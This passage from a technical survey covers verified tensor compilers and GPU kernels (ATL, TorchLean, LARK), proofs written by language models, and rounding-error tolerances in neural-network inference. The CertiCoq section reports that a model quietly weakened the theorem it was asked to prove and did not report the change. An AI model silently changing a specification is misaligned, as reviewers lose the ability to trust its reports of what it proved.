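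The most complete example is ATL, a small language for tensor programs. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues built its optimiser inside the proof assistant Rocq (*Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites*, 2022) and then proved the translation from ATL to C correct (*A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language*, 2024). Liu's *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (2026) describes both parts in detail.

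An ATL program states what each tensor element is, without fixing an order of computation. For example, this program has two stages:

$$b_i = f(i), \qquad y_i = b_{i-1} + b_i \quad \text{for } 0 \le i < n.$$

The program computes $y_i = b_{i-1} + b_i$, with a guard that replaces $b_{-1}$ with zero. Compiled directly, it fills a buffer with all the $b_i$ and then reads the buffer to compute the $y_i$. To fuse the stages, the user first applies a rewrite that replaces $b$ with its definition. Another rewrite replaces "element $k$ of the tensor whose elements are $f(0), \dots, f(n-1)$" with $f(k)$, provided that $0 \le k < n$. The loop bounds guarantee this condition for $k = i$, but for $k = i-1$ the guard is also needed to ensure that $i - 1 \ge 0$. Rocq collects these facts automatically. The result is $y_i = f(i-1) + f(i)$, which needs no buffer but computes most values of $f$ twice.

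Every rewrite in ATL is a theorem that holds for tensors of any size, and Rocq checks each use of it. ATL performs the rewrite by applying the theorem itself, so a mistake in matching the pattern or checking the condition makes the step fail. TensorRight's proofs, by contrast, cover only handwritten copies of XLA's rules.

Some optimisations also change where results go in memory. Tiling, for example, computes a matrix product in small blocks to keep data in the cache. In a 4 × 4 product, the entry in row 1, column 0 (counting from zero) belongs at position 4 of the output array. With 2 × 2 blocks, it is the third entry computed, so a compiler that stores values in the order they are computed puts it at position 2. ATL therefore has reshape operators, such as transpose, split and flatten, which are ordinary functions on tensors in a proof and which the compiler implements by changing the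 address of each write.

Tiling also needs padding when the sizes don't divide evenly. Ten elements in blocks of four take up three blocks with 12 places. The user can introduce the blocks with the identity

$$v = \text{truncate}_{10}\big(\text{flatten}(\text{split}_4(v))\big),$$

which adds two zeros and removes them again. The compiled loop has a guard, so it never writes to the two extra places.

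While proving the compiler correct, Liu and colleagues found that truncation alone is unsafe. If a program generates $n$ elements and drops the first two, the compiled loop writes element $i$ to position $i - 2$, so its first write goes to position $-2$. The proved rewrites never produce such a program because they remove only padding, but a user could write one. The researchers added a type system that tracks where the padding is and rejects any program that truncates anything else. The correctness theorem covers every program that passes this check. It describes the complete final state of memory, so it also rules out stray writes.

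ATL's compiled code ran about as fast as Halide's when Liu used both to blur a 2,000 × 2,000 image on an eight-core processor. A two-stage version took 3.71 milliseconds in ATL and 3.75 in Halide, and a tiled version took 1.24 in ATL and 1.13 in Halide. ATL can also express changes that Halide can't, such as turning a convolution into a matrix product.

ATL is far from a production stack for neural networks. Its users must choose every optimisation and write it as a proof script, and even the script for the blur is long. ATL generates C for ordinary processors, not GPU code, and its formal model of C has no parallel loops, although the benchmarks ran the outer loops in parallel. Clang, an ordinary compiler, then compiles the C with a setting that lets it reorder floating-point operations. CompCert could replace clang, but the two theorems couldn't be combined directly, because ATL's model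 of C uses real numbers and CompCert's uses floating-point numbers.

*A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to sparse tensors, which store only some of their elements. In another extension, Liu proved properties of CuTe, NVIDIA's library for describing data layouts in GPU kernels, including conditions under which simple loops can safely use a permuted layout.

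### TorchLean: one meaning for execution and proof

ATL starts from a program in its own language, but most networks exist as PyTorch code, exported graphs and GPU kernels. Each conversion between these forms can change a detail such as the padding or the attention mask, and a proof about one form then no longer applies to the other. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a library for writing, training and analysing networks inside the proof assistant Lean, using an interface similar to PyTorch's.

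TorchLean translates a network into a computation graph in which each operator has a precise mathematical definition. The graph's meaning is the function obtained by applying the operators in order. Users can interpret the graph with real numbers to prove properties of it, with 32-bit floating-point numbers to run it, or with intervals to bound its outputs. All three uses start from the same graph, so users don't have to export the model before analysing it.

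Tensor shapes are part of the types, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched shapes before it runs. Like any shape check, this misses errors such as a transposed square matrix.

George and colleagues also proved that TorchLean computes gradients correctly. Training frameworks find gradients by going backwards through the graph and multiplying by each operator's derivative. If several operators use the same value, the framework adds their contributions. For $y = x^2 + 3x$, the path through the square contributes $2x$ and the other path contributes 3, so the derivative is $2x + 3$. The theorem covers every well-typed graph of supported operators, provided that each operator's derivative rule is correct. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so this condition can't hold there.

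This proof covers the graph but not the GPU code that runs it. For speed, TorchLean can call CUDA kernels for matrix products, convolutions, attention and other operators. Lean passes tensors to these kernels and uses their output without a proof that they compute the operators correctly. George and colleagues mark each such call as an unverified boundary. For example, TorchLean contains proofs that FlashAttention, which computes attention in tiles, gives the same result as the standard formula. An error in the CUDA code for it could still produce wrong numbers, and ruling that out requires a proof about the kernel itself.

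### LARK: a new proof for every kernel

LARK, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, provides proofs that kernels are correct by comparing them with PyTorch code. The kernels can be written in PTX, CUDA or HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Language-model agents write a separate proof for each kernel, and Lean checks it. LARK does not include a verified compiler.

All the proofs use the same model of a GPU, which people reviewed and fixed before any kernel arrived. The model describes registers, the different kinds of memory and the effect of each operation. It treats certain events as faults, such as reading uninitialized data or failing to finish within a set number of steps. A kernel that can fault gets no certificate. To check the definitions, the researchers ran each operation on a real GPU with random inputs and found that they had defined one instruction as $e^x$ when the hardware computes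 $2^x$.

A fixed program translates the kernel's text into data for Lean. LARK then prints this data back as text and compares it with the original, byte for byte. Users therefore have to trust the printing code (320 lines for PTX) instead of the 1,405 lines that read the kernel.

Like Volta, the model runs threads one at a time between barriers, so LARK has to prove that the kernel has no data races. For any two threads $u$ and $v$ between the same barriers, let $W$ be the set of locations a thread writes and $R$ the set it reads. The proof must show that

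$$W(u) \cap W(v) = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad W(u) \cap R(v) = \emptyset.$$

LARK usually uses the kernel's address formulas to generate proofs that no thread writes to a location that another thread uses, and an agent tries the remaining cases. Known theory implies that such a kernel gives the same result in every thread order. Zhang and colleagues assume this theory instead of proving it in Lean.

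Next comes the comparison with PyTorch. A kernel is a long list of instructions that never mentions a matrix or a sum. An agent first regroups the instructions into nested loops, and Lean checks that the regrouped program always ends in the same state as the original. The loops make induction possible. For example, a kernel might multiply matrices $A$ and $B$ in 16 rounds, using 16 columns of $A$ in each. After $t$ rounds, the running total for row $r$ and column $c$ should be

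$$\sum_{k=0}^{16t-1} A_{rk}B_{kc}.$$

An agent proves that this holds at the start and that each round preserves it. After 16 rounds, the sum has all 256 terms and equals the entry of $AB$.

Regrouping saves work only on complicated kernels. Without it, a proof for FlashAttention took 29% more input tokens, but proofs for ReLU and a matrix product took fewer.

If Lean rejects a proof, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. LARK accepts only complete proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, so a mistaken or dishonest agent can waste money but can't obtain a certificate for a theorem whose proof Lean hasn't checked.

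### How many kernels LARK can prove

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 kernels that each carry out a single operator, such as softmax or a convolution. Four language models tried to verify the same kernels:

| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP | Input tokens per proved PTX kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 315 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 715 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 million |
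| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 446 million |

The two weakest models proved only the three simplest kernels, which makes their averages look low. Most of the input is earlier dialogue that the agent resends at every turn. GLM 5.3 wrote only about 8 million tokens per proved PTX kernel. Its PTX and CUDA proofs cost about $73 each, counting failed attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operators correct, including FlashAttention. It used 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens per kernel. GLM 5.3 proved one of the five correct and used 374 million input tokens per kernel on average.

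No model proved the theorem for depthwise convolution, which treats each channel separately. The proof has to follow 26 consecutive matrix operations through several levels of thread groups. The theorem appears to be true, but the agents ran out of attempts or money. A missing certificate, like a solver's timeout, is not evidence of a bug.

The researchers also introduced single errors, such as a missing barrier or a wrong loop bound, into kernels that LARK had certified. LARK rejected all 42 faulty versions.

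LARK certified nine of ten further kernels from widely used libraries, including vLLM and FlashInfer. In the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, a thread reads an output element while another thread may be writing it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless, but the proof requires that no race exists. LARK certified the kernel after a one-line change removed the read.

However, the researchers had to adapt the production kernels first, and eight of the nine certificates apply to versions that behave differently from the originals. Some changes are small, such as using 32-bit instead of 64-bit indices. Others remove an important part of the kernel. For example, the original vLLM kernel for AWQ, a method that compresses weights to 4 bits, decompresses the weights before multiplying, but the certified version starts with 16-bit weights and omits that step.

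### What a LARK certificate leaves out

In LARK's model, memory has no upper limit, and the theorem describes only the output region. A kernel could therefore write the correct result, overwrite other data beyond the end of the tensor and still receive a certificate. Racer found an error of this kind in flash-linear-attention. ATL's theorem covers all of memory, so it would exclude such an error.

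LARK also fixes the tensor sizes, so each new size needs another proof. It rejects atomic operations, bfloat16 and the asynchronous instructions that the fastest kernels on recent GPUs use. The certified PTX kernels were still 2.6 times as fast as torch.compile's on average, but the tensors were small and every kernel finished within about 11 microseconds. On batched matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's library was about 1.3 times as fast, partly because it can use the instructions LARK rejects.

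ProofWright, an earlier system by Chatterjee and colleagues, also uses language models to verify CUDA kernels. Agents annotate a kernel, and the program verifier VerCors uses the annotations to prove that the kernel's threads access memory safely. According to Zhang and colleagues, ProofWright proves equivalence only for kernels that work element by element, with one output per thread. People also have to prepare each kernel and check the agents' annotations. LARK handles matrix products and attention, and no one has to review what its agents write about a kernel.

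### Does AI make verified compilers affordable?

Machine-written proofs weaken both old objections to verified compilers, that they cost too much and that every change requires new proof work. So far, the evidence that these proofs reduce cost is stronger than the evidence that they make changes easier.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the correctness of a pass in CertiCoq, a compiler that translates Rocq's programming language to C. The pass gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns $f(g(x))$ into "let $a = g(x)$, then compute $f(a)$". Human experts had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a related pass. The model used that proof as a template and produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours. The human suggested what to work on next, explained some steps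 in plain language and, near the end, corrected two commands.

The 96 hours are the total time from the project's start to its end. Paraskevopoulou supervised the model alongside other work and didn't record the hours spent. The existing proof also helped a great deal. The model stalled when it tried to complete a different, partial proof of about 1,200 lines that a human had abandoned. The experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly adapt a proof method, not that it can invent one. The model's finished proof covers only programs that terminate, but this matters less for neural networks whose loops have fixed lengths.

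Models can probably repair a proof after the compiler changes, since this resembles adapting a proof to a related pass. But Paraskevopoulou didn't test repair, and the machine-written proof is longer than its template, which could make it harder to maintain. LARK avoids having to maintain proofs by writing a new one whenever the kernel changes.

Supporting new hardware still requires a person to define what its instructions do. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 39 person-days to add CUDA to a system built for PTX. Adding HIP was easier because it resembles CUDA, and took about a third as many lines of code and documentation. As proofs require less effort, writing these definitions will probably make up a growing share of the work.

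### What people still have to review

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. In the CertiCoq project, Paraskevopoulou wanted to prove that if a source program runs forever, so does the program a compiler pass produces from it. The usual proof shows that the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the source, but in this pass it can take fewer, for example two instead of three for a simple function call. The model removed the step requirement from the theorem and proved the weaker statement without reporting the change. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the missing part.

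Reviewers have to read the final theorem and every definition it depends on. For a tensor compiler or kernel, this includes the meaning of each operator, the model of the hardware, the conditions on the input and where the output should appear. They don't have to read the proof or any intermediate statement that the final theorem doesn't include. Liu used long lists of conditions on memory addresses to prove the ATL compiler correct, but most of them don't appear in the final theorem, and a mistake in those that don't can't make the theorem true of a faulty compiler.

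The Lean version of the PyTorch code is the definition in LARK that most needs review, because agents help write it and no proof connects it to PyTorch. The researchers test it by running both versions on random inputs. If these tests missed an error in the Lean version, LARK could certify a kernel with the same error and reject a correct one.

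## Rounding error and how much tolerance it requires

Volta, Racer, LARK and most of the graph checkers prove equality over the real numbers, so their proofs don't cover rounding. Anyone who compares two programs' outputs has to know how large a difference rounding can cause, because correct programs fail if the tolerance is too tight, and bugs such as the wrong variance formula in FlagGems pass if it is too loose.

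### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ upwards, neighbouring numbers are therefore 2 apart, and $2^{24} + 1$ lies exactly halfway between two of them. The hardware resolves such ties in favour of the number whose last digit is even, here $2^{24}$. So in 32-bit arithmetic

$$(2^{24} + 1) + 1 = 2^{24}, \qquad 2^{24} + (1 + 1) = 2^{24} + 2.$$

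Addition is not associative, and a compiler that regroups a sum can change the result.

The usual way to bound the damage is to treat each operation as exact and then multiply the result by a factor close to 1. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, barring overflow and underflow,

$$\text{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

Here fl means the computed result, and $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. The value of $u$ is $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004, for bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits.

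Suppose a program adds $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from left to right. The first term takes part in all $n-1$ additions, and each addition multiplies it by another factor $1 + \delta$. Later terms pass through fewer additions. A product of $k$ such factors lies between $(1-u)^k$ and $(1+u)^k$, so if $ku < 1$, it differs from 1 by at most

$$\gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku}.$$

When $ku$ is small, this is roughly $ku$. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives a bound on the difference between the computed sum $\hat{s}$ and the exact sum $s$:

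$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|.$$

Tree summation adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. If $n$ is a power of two, every term passes through $\log_2 n$ additions, so $\gamma_{\log_2 n}$ replaces $\gamma_{n-1}$ in the error bound. The parallel order usually used on GPUs for speed therefore also has the smaller error bound.

### A dot product with 4,096 terms

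In a dot product, each multiplication also rounds. With 4,096 terms, a term can accumulate 4,096 rounding factors if the products are added in sequence, but only 13 if they are added in a tree, one from the multiplication and 12 from the additions. The table gives the error bounds as a fraction of $\sum |a_i b_i|$, the sum of the products' absolute values.

| Running total kept in | In sequence, worst case | In sequence, probabilistic | Tree, worst case |
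|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.00024 | 0.000015 | 0.0000008 |
| bfloat16 | No bound | 1.9 | 0.054 |

The middle column uses a formula from *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026). If rounding errors are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel, so the bound grows with the square root of the number of operations. The bound holds with probability at least 99.93%.

For sequential summation in bfloat16, $ku$ is $4{,}096/256 = 16$, so the worst-case formula, which requires $ku < 1$, does not apply. The actual error can also be large. If all 4,096 products equal 1, the program returns 256 instead of 4,096. The running total stops growing at 256 because the next bfloat16 number is 258, so $256 + 1$ is a tie and rounds back to 256 every time. These rounding errors all have the same sign, so the probabilistic bound's assumption fails too. Summing in a tree returns exactly 4,096 because every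 partial sum is a power of two.

Hardware normally multiplies bfloat16 numbers but keeps the running total in 32-bit floating point. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so the 32-bit format can hold it exactly. Errors come only from the additions and from rounding the final result.

Even in 32 bits, the worst-case bound can be useless when positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose the 4,096 products have absolute values around 1 and random signs. Their absolute values add up to about 4,096, but their sum is typically around 64. The sequential bound allows an error of up to 1, or about 1.6% of such a result. If the exact sum is 0.5, the computed sum could have the wrong sign and still be within the bound.

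### Fixed tolerances

The simplest tolerance is a constant, such as the 0.01 that Emerge uses by default or the 0.0001 in Axon's random tests. A constant tolerance is the same for a sum of 16 terms as for a sum of 16,000.

Shashank (2026), in *DTX*, instead scales the tolerance with the length of the sum. DTX is a chip design that adds everything in trees, and its tests compare each result with a 64-bit reference. For sums of $K$ terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the permitted relative error is

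$$2^{-20}\left(1 + \frac{\log_2 K}{8}\right),$$

which is 0.0000024 for 4,096 terms, plus an absolute allowance of 0.000001. All 78,292 values that the training tests compared this way passed. When one test program broke the rules by feeding a result already rounded to bfloat16 into another matrix product, the difference was 5,340 times the tolerance. However, the relative part depends on the size of the result, whereas the rounding bound depends on the sum of absolute values. With enough cancellation, a correct program could fail.

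A single tolerance is even harder to choose for a whole network. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu et al., 2025) gives two reasons. Errors build up from layer to layer, so a tolerance that suits the first layer may be too strict for the last. Different parts of a network also use different number formats, and it is often impossible to rerun everything in 32 bits for comparison because kernels such as FlashAttention only accept low-precision inputs.

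### TAO: bounds for one operator at a time

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, lets customers check whether a cloud provider ran the model they paid for. The provider and the person checking may use different GPUs, so their results rarely match bit for bit.

TAO computes a rounding bound for each operator by following the error through its steps. If a step computes $f(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ from inputs with errors of at most $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$, its output has an error of roughly

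$$\varepsilon_f \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \varepsilon_i + u\,|f|.$$

TAO tracks both the error an operator inherits from its inputs and the new error it adds. In softmax, for example, subtracting the row's maximum gives $z$ with some error $\varepsilon_z$. Exponentiating multiplies this error by $e^z$, and the exponential routine adds at most $2u\,e^z$ of its own. TAO treats the sum and the division the same way. Operators that only move data add no new error.

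Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry these bounds from one operator to the next through to the output of a deep network. A worst-case bound must allow for every operator amplifying the incoming error as much as it can. If each of 32 layers could double an error, the bound would grow by a factor of about 4 billion, even if the layers hardly amplified real errors. In the three models that Yao and colleagues traced, measured errors stayed almost flat from the first operator to the last.

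TAO avoids propagating rounding error through the graph by narrowing a disagreement to one operator. The provider splits the graph into pieces, and the challenger finds the first piece whose outputs differ too much. They repeat this on that piece until a single operator is left. With two pieces per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested. Both sides agree on the last operator's inputs, so only its own rounding matters.

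Even for a single operator, the theoretical bounds are loose. In the language model Qwen3-8B, most operators had bounds between 0.001 and 0.01, but results on different GPUs mostly differed by only 0.000001 to 0.00001. TAO therefore also uses calibrated thresholds. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and recorded each operator's differences at the median, the 99th percentile and other points of the distribution. They set the threshold at each point to three times the largest difference found there across all inputs and pairs of GPUs. A fault that shifts every element slightly can then exceed the threshold at the median even if no single element is far off.

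The calibrated thresholds raised no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. This is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, and it applies to 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU types used for calibration. A new GPU or an unusual kind of input could produce larger differences, whereas a theoretical bound needs no calibration. (A strict check would have to allow twice the theoretical bound, because the run used for comparison rounds too.)

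Yao and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest provider could exploit a loose tolerance. Their simulated provider tried to change the model's prediction by adding small errors to many operators, each within the tolerance. Under worst-case bounds, this worked in up to 59% of attempts on the language model BERT-large and 13% on Qwen3-8B. Under the probabilistic bounds, it worked in at most 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and never on BERT-large. It never worked under the calibrated thresholds.

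### TTrace: measuring how far a small error grows

TTrace, the system of Jiang and colleagues, compares distributed training with a run on one device and needs no calibration on other hardware. It runs the single-device reference twice, the second time with a random change to the input about as large as one rounding error. The difference between the two runs at each layer shows how much the network amplifies small errors, and TTrace uses it to set that layer's threshold. It measures the difference between two tensors $A$ and $B$ as a single number, the size of $A - B$ relative to the size of $A$.

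The method works only if correct networks don't amplify errors much. Suppose each layer multiplies an incoming error by at most $C$ and adds a new error of at most $r$. After $L$ layers, the error is at most

$$r\,(1 + C + C^2 + \dots + C^{L-1}).$$

For $C = 1$ and 128 layers, this is $128r$. For $C = 1.1$, it is about 2 million times $r$, which is too large for any threshold to separate rounding from bugs. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a newly initialised transformer layer, $C$ is very likely to be at most slightly above 1, and closer to 1 in wider layers. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, but TTrace can run its comparison before training starts.

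In TTrace's measurements on a 128-layer model, rounding differences stayed around the size of a single bfloat16 rounding error, while the two plotted bugs caused differences about 100 times as large. One bug selected the wrong word embeddings. Its effect was obvious in the first few layers but gradually shrank in later ones, so comparing only the final outputs could have missed it. The training loss was an even poorer guide, taking 4,000 steps (6 hours and 40 minutes) to drift 3% from the reference, whereas TTrace found the bug in one step (54 seconds). In total, TTrace detected 14 bugs in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, three of them new.

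To locate a bug, TTrace gives each module the same inputs in both programs, so that errors from earlier modules can't reach it. TAO also compares small parts on agreed inputs, and in both cases this keeps the tolerance small.

Amazon's Plumbline also sets its tolerance by measurement. For the gradients of each group of layers, Wen and colleagues measure the noise between two identical runs and the noise between the reference in bfloat16 and in 32 bits. A check fails if the error exceeds four times the larger of the two. Where the tolerance might hide a particular fault, Plumbline inserts that fault into a copy of the data and accepts the result only if the check catches the fault. This gives direct evidence that the tolerance is tight enough, at least for the inserted faults.

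### Bounds for a whole graph

Calibrated and measured thresholds depend on the inputs tested. A bound for the whole graph would cover every input in a given range. TorchLean, a Lean library by George and colleagues, has the components for such bounds, including interval arithmetic and a model of rounding for use in proofs.

In interval arithmetic, each operator takes a range for every input and returns a range guaranteed to contain the output. To allow for rounding, it lowers the bottom of the output range and raises the top. Applying the operators in order gives a range for the network's output, which by induction contains both the exact result and the rounded one. For functions such as the exponential, TorchLean can take guaranteed ranges from outside libraries.

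The ranges can become much wider than necessary. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, because it doesn't record that both operands are the same number. TorchLean also supports affine bounds, which express each value as a linear function of earlier ones, so $x - x$ can come out as zero. These bounds still grow with depth, the same problem that led Yao and colleagues to stop at single operators. They seem better suited to small networks, such as the controllers among George and colleagues' examples, than to large language models.

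### When rounding changes the chosen token

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, the program always chooses the token with the highest logit. Suppose the reference gives its top token the logit $a$ and some other token the logit $b$, and every logit in the deployed program differs from the reference by at most $e$. The deployed logits $a'$ and $b'$ then satisfy

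$$a' - b' \ge (a - e) - (b + e) = (a - b) - 2e.$$

If each logit differs by at most $e$ between the two programs, and the gap between the two highest logits in one program is greater than $2e$, both programs rank the same token first. At a gap of exactly $2e$, the top two tokens could tie in the other program. If $e$ instead bounds each program's distance from the exact result, the programs can differ by up to $2e$, so the gap has to exceed $4e$.

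This condition qualifies TAO's attack results. The simulated provider tried to promote tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and divided into five groups by how far they scored below the top token. The reported averages imply that even tokens in the closest group were typically about 18 points behind. With the threefold safety margin, the attack narrowed the gap by about 2 points. That is far too little to promote a random token, but it would probably be enough to reverse a near tie between the top two.

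Near ties happen in ordinary use. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

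One changed token has such large effects because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. After the first differing token, the two runs are processing different texts. The difference between their logits then comes from the texts rather than from rounding, so no rounding bound limits it. In reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, this can also change the final answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can affect measured accuracy.

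Comparing complete answers is therefore a poor test of whether two implementations are equivalent. Giving both the same text and comparing their logits at every position is more informative. This keeps the inputs equal and shows which positions have gaps too small for the condition to hold.

### Fixing the order of operations

If every program performed the same operations in the same order, no tolerance would be needed. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix product on the same data 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. It found that most of the variation in language model servers does not come from threads finishing in an unpredictable order.

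The variation comes from the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. When the batch is large, the GPU's cores all have enough work even if each one adds up whole rows. When the batch is small, the kernel splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of additions. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service.

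In one of Thinking Machines' tests, a row multiplied by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the row was processed alone or with 2,047 others. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to about 2 billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total. The worst-case bound on the error in each result is much larger, at about 500,000.

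A kernel is "batch-invariant" if the order of additions for each request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. In a typical language model, three kinds of operator need changes: normalisation, matrix products and attention. For matrix products, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. For attention, they split the stored keys into pieces of fixed size, so 1,000 keys always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than however many equal pieces the GPU has room for. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

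In a test of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, the standard version of the vLLM engine took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, or 62% slower than the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for another engine, SGLang, using some of the same kernels. Both measurements date from September 2025, when the technique was new, so later versions may well be faster. The software settings that TAO uses to make PyTorch more deterministic slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, but they don't remove differences between types of GPU.

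Reproducibility can be worth its drawbacks in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to train the model. If the two programs round differently, the model trains on answers generated with different probabilities from those the training program computes. In Thinking Machines' experiment, training collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for this difference. When both programs produced identical bits, training was stable without a correction.

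Identical bits are no evidence of correctness, though. Shashank points out that a reference built to copy a chip's exact order of additions is a second copy of the same design. If both contain the same wrongly truncated constant, their outputs will be identical and wrong.

### Proving kernels equal in 32-bit arithmetic

Proofs usually avoid floating-point numbers because solvers handle them slowly, as Axon's 248-second check showed. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) proves equality directly in 32-bit arithmetic for CUDA kernels that language models wrote. A fixed program translates each kernel into Lean, and TorchLean defines the meaning of the PyTorch reference. An SMT solver first tries to prove that the kernel and the reference agree. If it fails, a language model can continue the proof in Lean.

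The 30 test problems came from KernelBench and included activation functions, matrix products and softmax. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with a proof of equivalence for all 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18. The translation into Lean assumes that threads don't interfere with each other and turns the kernel into a sequential program, so a separate tool, VerCors, has to prove that the kernel is free of data races and memory errors. Both proofs succeeded for 22 of Claude's kernels and 11 of GPT's.

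Some of the rejected kernels were correct over the real numbers. For example, Claude implemented ReLU as "return 0 if $y < 0$, otherwise return $y$". Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which is not less than zero, so when $y$ was $-0$ the kernel returned $-0$ where the reference returns $+0$. Claude fixed this in a later attempt. In softmax, GPT found the largest score with a CUDA function that ignores NaN ("not a number"), the value that marks an invalid result. The reference's maximum passes NaN on, so the two disagree on any row that contains it. GPT made the same mistake in all five attempts.

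Exponentials need special treatment because the floating-point standard doesn't require them to be correctly rounded. Browne and colleagues represent the exponential as an unknown function in both the reference and the kernel, as MLIR-TV does with addition. The proof then holds for whatever the hardware computes, as long as both use the same routine. When GPT replaced the standard exponential with a faster approximate one, the proof failed because the approximation is treated as a different function.

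This precision requires the kernel to follow the reference's order of operations. For a matrix product, the specification includes the order of additions, so a kernel that adds in a tree or splits the sum among cores would fail even if it were more accurate. Those changes make kernels fast, but Browne and colleagues say that speed was not their aim. The specification also fixes one order, whereas PyTorch's own library can change its order with the batch size, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the kernel returns the same bits as PyTorch on a real GPU. Users also have to trust the solver's results and the translation from CUDA.

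For kernels that reorder sums, proving equivalence over the real numbers and bounding the rounding error is still the more practical choice. This works only if a small rounding error is the sole difference between the two programs.

### A compiler fault that real arithmetic hides

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults, one of which involved the XLA compiler for Google's TPUs. According to InfoQ (2025), the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

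*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a precision mismatch in the step that selects the next token. The models computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, and a compiler setting allowed XLA to keep some values at the higher precision. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token could be dropped from consideration.

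In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.5012. One operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and returns 0.5012. Another rounds the probabilities to bfloat16, which turns 0.5012 into 0.5, and keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that maximum. Since 0.5 is less than 0.5012, it discards the most probable token, even though the rounding error is only 0.0012, well within a tolerance such as Emerge's 0.01.

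Over the real numbers, both operations use 0.5012 and the best token is kept, so a checker based on real arithmetic would approve the compiled program despite the fault. It would miss the XLA bug that reduced a rounding error to $x - x = 0$ for the same reason. Treating rounding as an unknown function could again expose the problem.

Fixing the mismatch exposed a second problem. The code saved time by using an approximate version of top-k, the operation that finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. An equivalence proof for the graph would not have caught this, because such a proof assumes that each operator matches its definition. Checking the operator would also be difficult, because Volta and similar tools don't support operations like top-k, whose control flow depends on the data.

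Anthropic withdrew the affected versions, switched to exact top-k with higher precision, and worked with the XLA team on a compiler fix. It also rolled back Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

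## Comparing networks that were deliberately changed

The checks described so far assume that two programs would agree if arithmetic were exact. That assumption fails for quantization, pruning and distillation, which change what a network computes in order to make it smaller or faster. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

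Suppose quantization rounds a weight from 0.34 to 0.3. The layer then computes $0.3x$ instead of $0.34x$. The two functions are not equal, and because their difference of $0.04x$ grows with $x$, no fixed bound on it holds for every real $x$. A useful comparison therefore bounds how far the two networks can differ on a stated set of inputs.

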